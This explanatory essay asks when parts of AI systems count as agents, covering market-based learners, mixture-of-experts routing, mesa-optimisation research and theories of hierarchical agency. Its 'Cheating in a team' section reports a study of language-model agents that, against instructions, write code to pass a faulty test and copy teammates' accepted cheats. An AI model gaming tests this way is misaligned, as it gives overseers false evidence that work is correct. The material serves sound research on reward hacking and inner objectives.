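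In experiments, the copies helped. With four choices worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, components with copies learned to bid closest to the true values. In a longer task with a reward only at the end, systems without copies failed to learn the best behaviour. In another task, the components had to open a door and reach a green goal. When the researchers moved the reward to a blue goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. Fewer of the market's weights changed, which Chang and colleagues call only suggestive evidence that its parts could learn more independently.

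The components' profits depend on how they do their jobs, but a component that never wins an auction keeps running. An earlier system, Eric Baum's Hayek, removed agents that went broke. Its parts therefore came closer to passing Dennett's test, even though Baum called such a system a "laissez-faire economy of idiots" in his 1996 paper. A program that follows a simple bidding rule can be at risk of deletion, and we can predict whether it will be deleted by tracking its balance. Being at risk therefore doesn't require much intelligence or make an intentional description necessary.

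The market in Chang and colleagues' system also retains central planning, because each bidder is a neural network whose weights all adjust to improve that bidder's profit.

### Experts with guaranteed work

Many large language models use a *mixture of experts*, in which separate blocks of units, called *experts*, each process only some of the text. A small network called a router scores the experts for each piece of text and sends the text to the few with the highest scores. An expert improves mainly by processing text during training, so experts that receive more text early on improve more and are then sent even more, while others may get almost none.

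An expert's supply of training thus depends on its performance, much as Dennett thought a neuron's supply of energy did. But engineers deliberately weaken the connection. One common method adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = *N* × (sum over experts of *f* × *P*)

*N* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of text an expert receives, and *P* is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25), or 1. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 4. The engineers multiply the penalty by a small constant so that balance doesn't matter more than accuracy.

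Even without the penalty, an expert wouldn't be trying to attract work. Gradient descent adjusts the experts and the router together to reduce the same error, and an expert has no separate reward for being chosen.

### Can training produce an optimiser?

An agent might also arise inside a network without anyone designing it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that lower the error. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the network it produces could also be an optimiser, and called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*.

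A trained network that is itself an optimizer might have a different objective from the one used to train it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a network trained in mazes where every door is red, which might look for red things instead of doors, much as a program trained to collect coins learned to run to the right. The paper compares this to evolution, which selects for passing on genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children.

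Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser as a network that runs an optimisation algorithm, and they warn against imagining a little agent hidden inside it. If a mesa-optimiser exists, the agent is the whole network, and its search may consist of parts that have no goals. Whether something is an optimiser in this sense depends on how it works inside, while Dennett's intentional systems need only behave in ways that the intentional stance can predict.

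The clearest evidence of learned optimisation comes from small networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own rule, which the network had to work out from the numbers so far, without changing its weights.

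In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the last. Suppose we don't know the multiplier and guess 0. Both predictions are then 0, so the errors are 2 and 4. To improve the guess, gradient descent multiplies each number by the error in predicting the next one and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 4, or 10. It multiplies this sum by a step size, here 0.1, and adds it to the guess. The guess becomes 1, and the prediction for the number after 4 is 4. A second step raises the guess to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 8.

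One simplified attention layer can take the first step. It multiplies the current number, 4, by each earlier number to get 4 and 8, and uses these to weight the numbers that followed:

0.1 × (4 × 2 + 8 × 4) = 4

The calculation requires each number to be stored beside the one before it, and von Oswald and colleagues found that the early layers of trained networks arranged the numbers this way. They concluded that later layers carried out a form of gradient-based learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, had found a similar process in networks trained specifically to learn from examples.

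Later work limits how far this result extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simple transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that it doesn't generally learn ordinary gradient descent. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts the evidence from simple learning tasks but lists as an open question which other objectives transformers can optimise internally.

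Having a goal also requires much more than taking an optimisation step. The attention layer performs a fixed calculation that happens to reduce an error. It doesn't compare possible answers or take extra steps when the error is still large, and the network can't change the sequence to make it easier to predict. Describing the layer as "trying to fit the data" gives the same predictions as describing it as computing a weighted sum. Better evidence of an inner goal would be a process that found new ways to reach the same outcome when researchers blocked the old ones.

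### Cheating in a team

When several language models work together, each part of the system can be something we already describe as an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such teams, with 20,111 agents in total. Most used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Since any member could attempt the whole task, these teams break the old rule that the parts must be less intelligent than the whole. This doesn't create a regress, because each member is a neural network that we can decompose into much simpler parts.

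Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests had a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to pass a particular test and had to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

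Vaid then changed what the agents read:

| What the agents saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No earlier work, and no explanation of what gets accepted | 4 of 68 |
| No earlier work, but a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 30 of 68 |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 59 of 172 |

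Agents may cheat because they take acceptance as permission, or because they learn from a teammate how to pass the faulty test. The second row supports the first explanation, since those agents had no code to copy. The last row suggests that learning the method matters too, because many agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect the information that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label registered as permission.

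The largest experiment connected agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment without a network, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

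We could predict how cheating spreads through one of these networks by treating it like a disease and using the rates of 44% and 2%, but we couldn't use that model to predict how the rates change when a label or a warning changes. To predict those changes, it helps to ask what the agents have learned about what gets accepted, and whether they are trying to get their work accepted. Before running the test, Vaid used research into how people follow group norms to predict that acceptance would drive copying. Nobody could yet have made that prediction from the weights. So, for now, we need an intentional description of the parts to predict how the team will behave.

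The description has to be specific to these agents, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own work made no difference to gpt-5.6-luna's behavior, although a theory of social pressure might lead us to expect one.

These agents still fail Dennett's test. An agent whose work was rejected didn't lose computing time or anything else it needed to keep running. Baum's bankrupt programs had much more at stake, but we can predict them with simple arithmetic. So whether a part has something to lose is a poor guide to whether we need the intentional stance to predict it.

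### Agents made of agents

A team made of agents isn't necessarily an agent itself. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed using Dennett's stances to decide, so that a group counts as an agent if it is useful to treat it as one. He is interested in systems where this works for both the whole and its parts, as it often does for a company and its employees. In Vaid's teams, the case for treating the members as agents is much stronger than the case for treating the team as one, because saying that a team "wants" to pass the tests adds little to what we can predict from its members.

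Kulveit argues that we lack a mathematical theory of systems whose parts are also agents, as people once lacked game theory for conflict and cooperation. He wants a theory that represents wholes and parts as the same kind of object, lets them have different beliefs, and lets each have goals about the other, as a company might want its employees to be more loyal. He also wants it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. His post describes these requirements but doesn't supply a theory that meets them.

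One reader responded with a small model in which a choice shows intent if some belief and some aim would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A player who thinks the opponent can foresee a definite choice, but not a coin flip, may do best by flipping, so flipping can show intent. The pair can also be treated as one agent that controls both choices. If both players flip, the pair gets the average of four possible outcomes, which can't be better than the best of the four. No aim makes flipping both coins the pair's single best option, so both players can have intent when the pair has none.

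Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, looks for principles that apply at every scale in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025). He prefers the term "coalition" to "hierarchy" because the factions in a political coalition are often coalitions too, whereas the layers of a hierarchy may work in completely different ways. The simplest way to combine the parts' goals is to add up how much each part values every option, but this lets a part with a slight preference change the outcome by exaggerating. Ngo therefore proposes that a coalition should decide by a procedure that rewards honesty, though he doesn't specify which one. He hopes such a theory will eventually help people find subagents inside AI systems and detect when the systems are lying.

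Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on these questions, including related work on groups and institutions. Some of them don't expect a single theory. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a company run entirely by AI agents, which we could describe as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as one agent pursuing a goal. It studies why different fields use different descriptions, and points out that the company might seem to share our aims under one description but not under another.

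Chang and colleagues proved for their auctions how the goals of the parts relate to the goal of the whole. The proof covers components that bid honestly under rules the researchers chose, and it doesn't show how to find such components in a network that learned by gradient descent. It also covers only two levels, and they left for future work the case where the components are themselves societies of agents.
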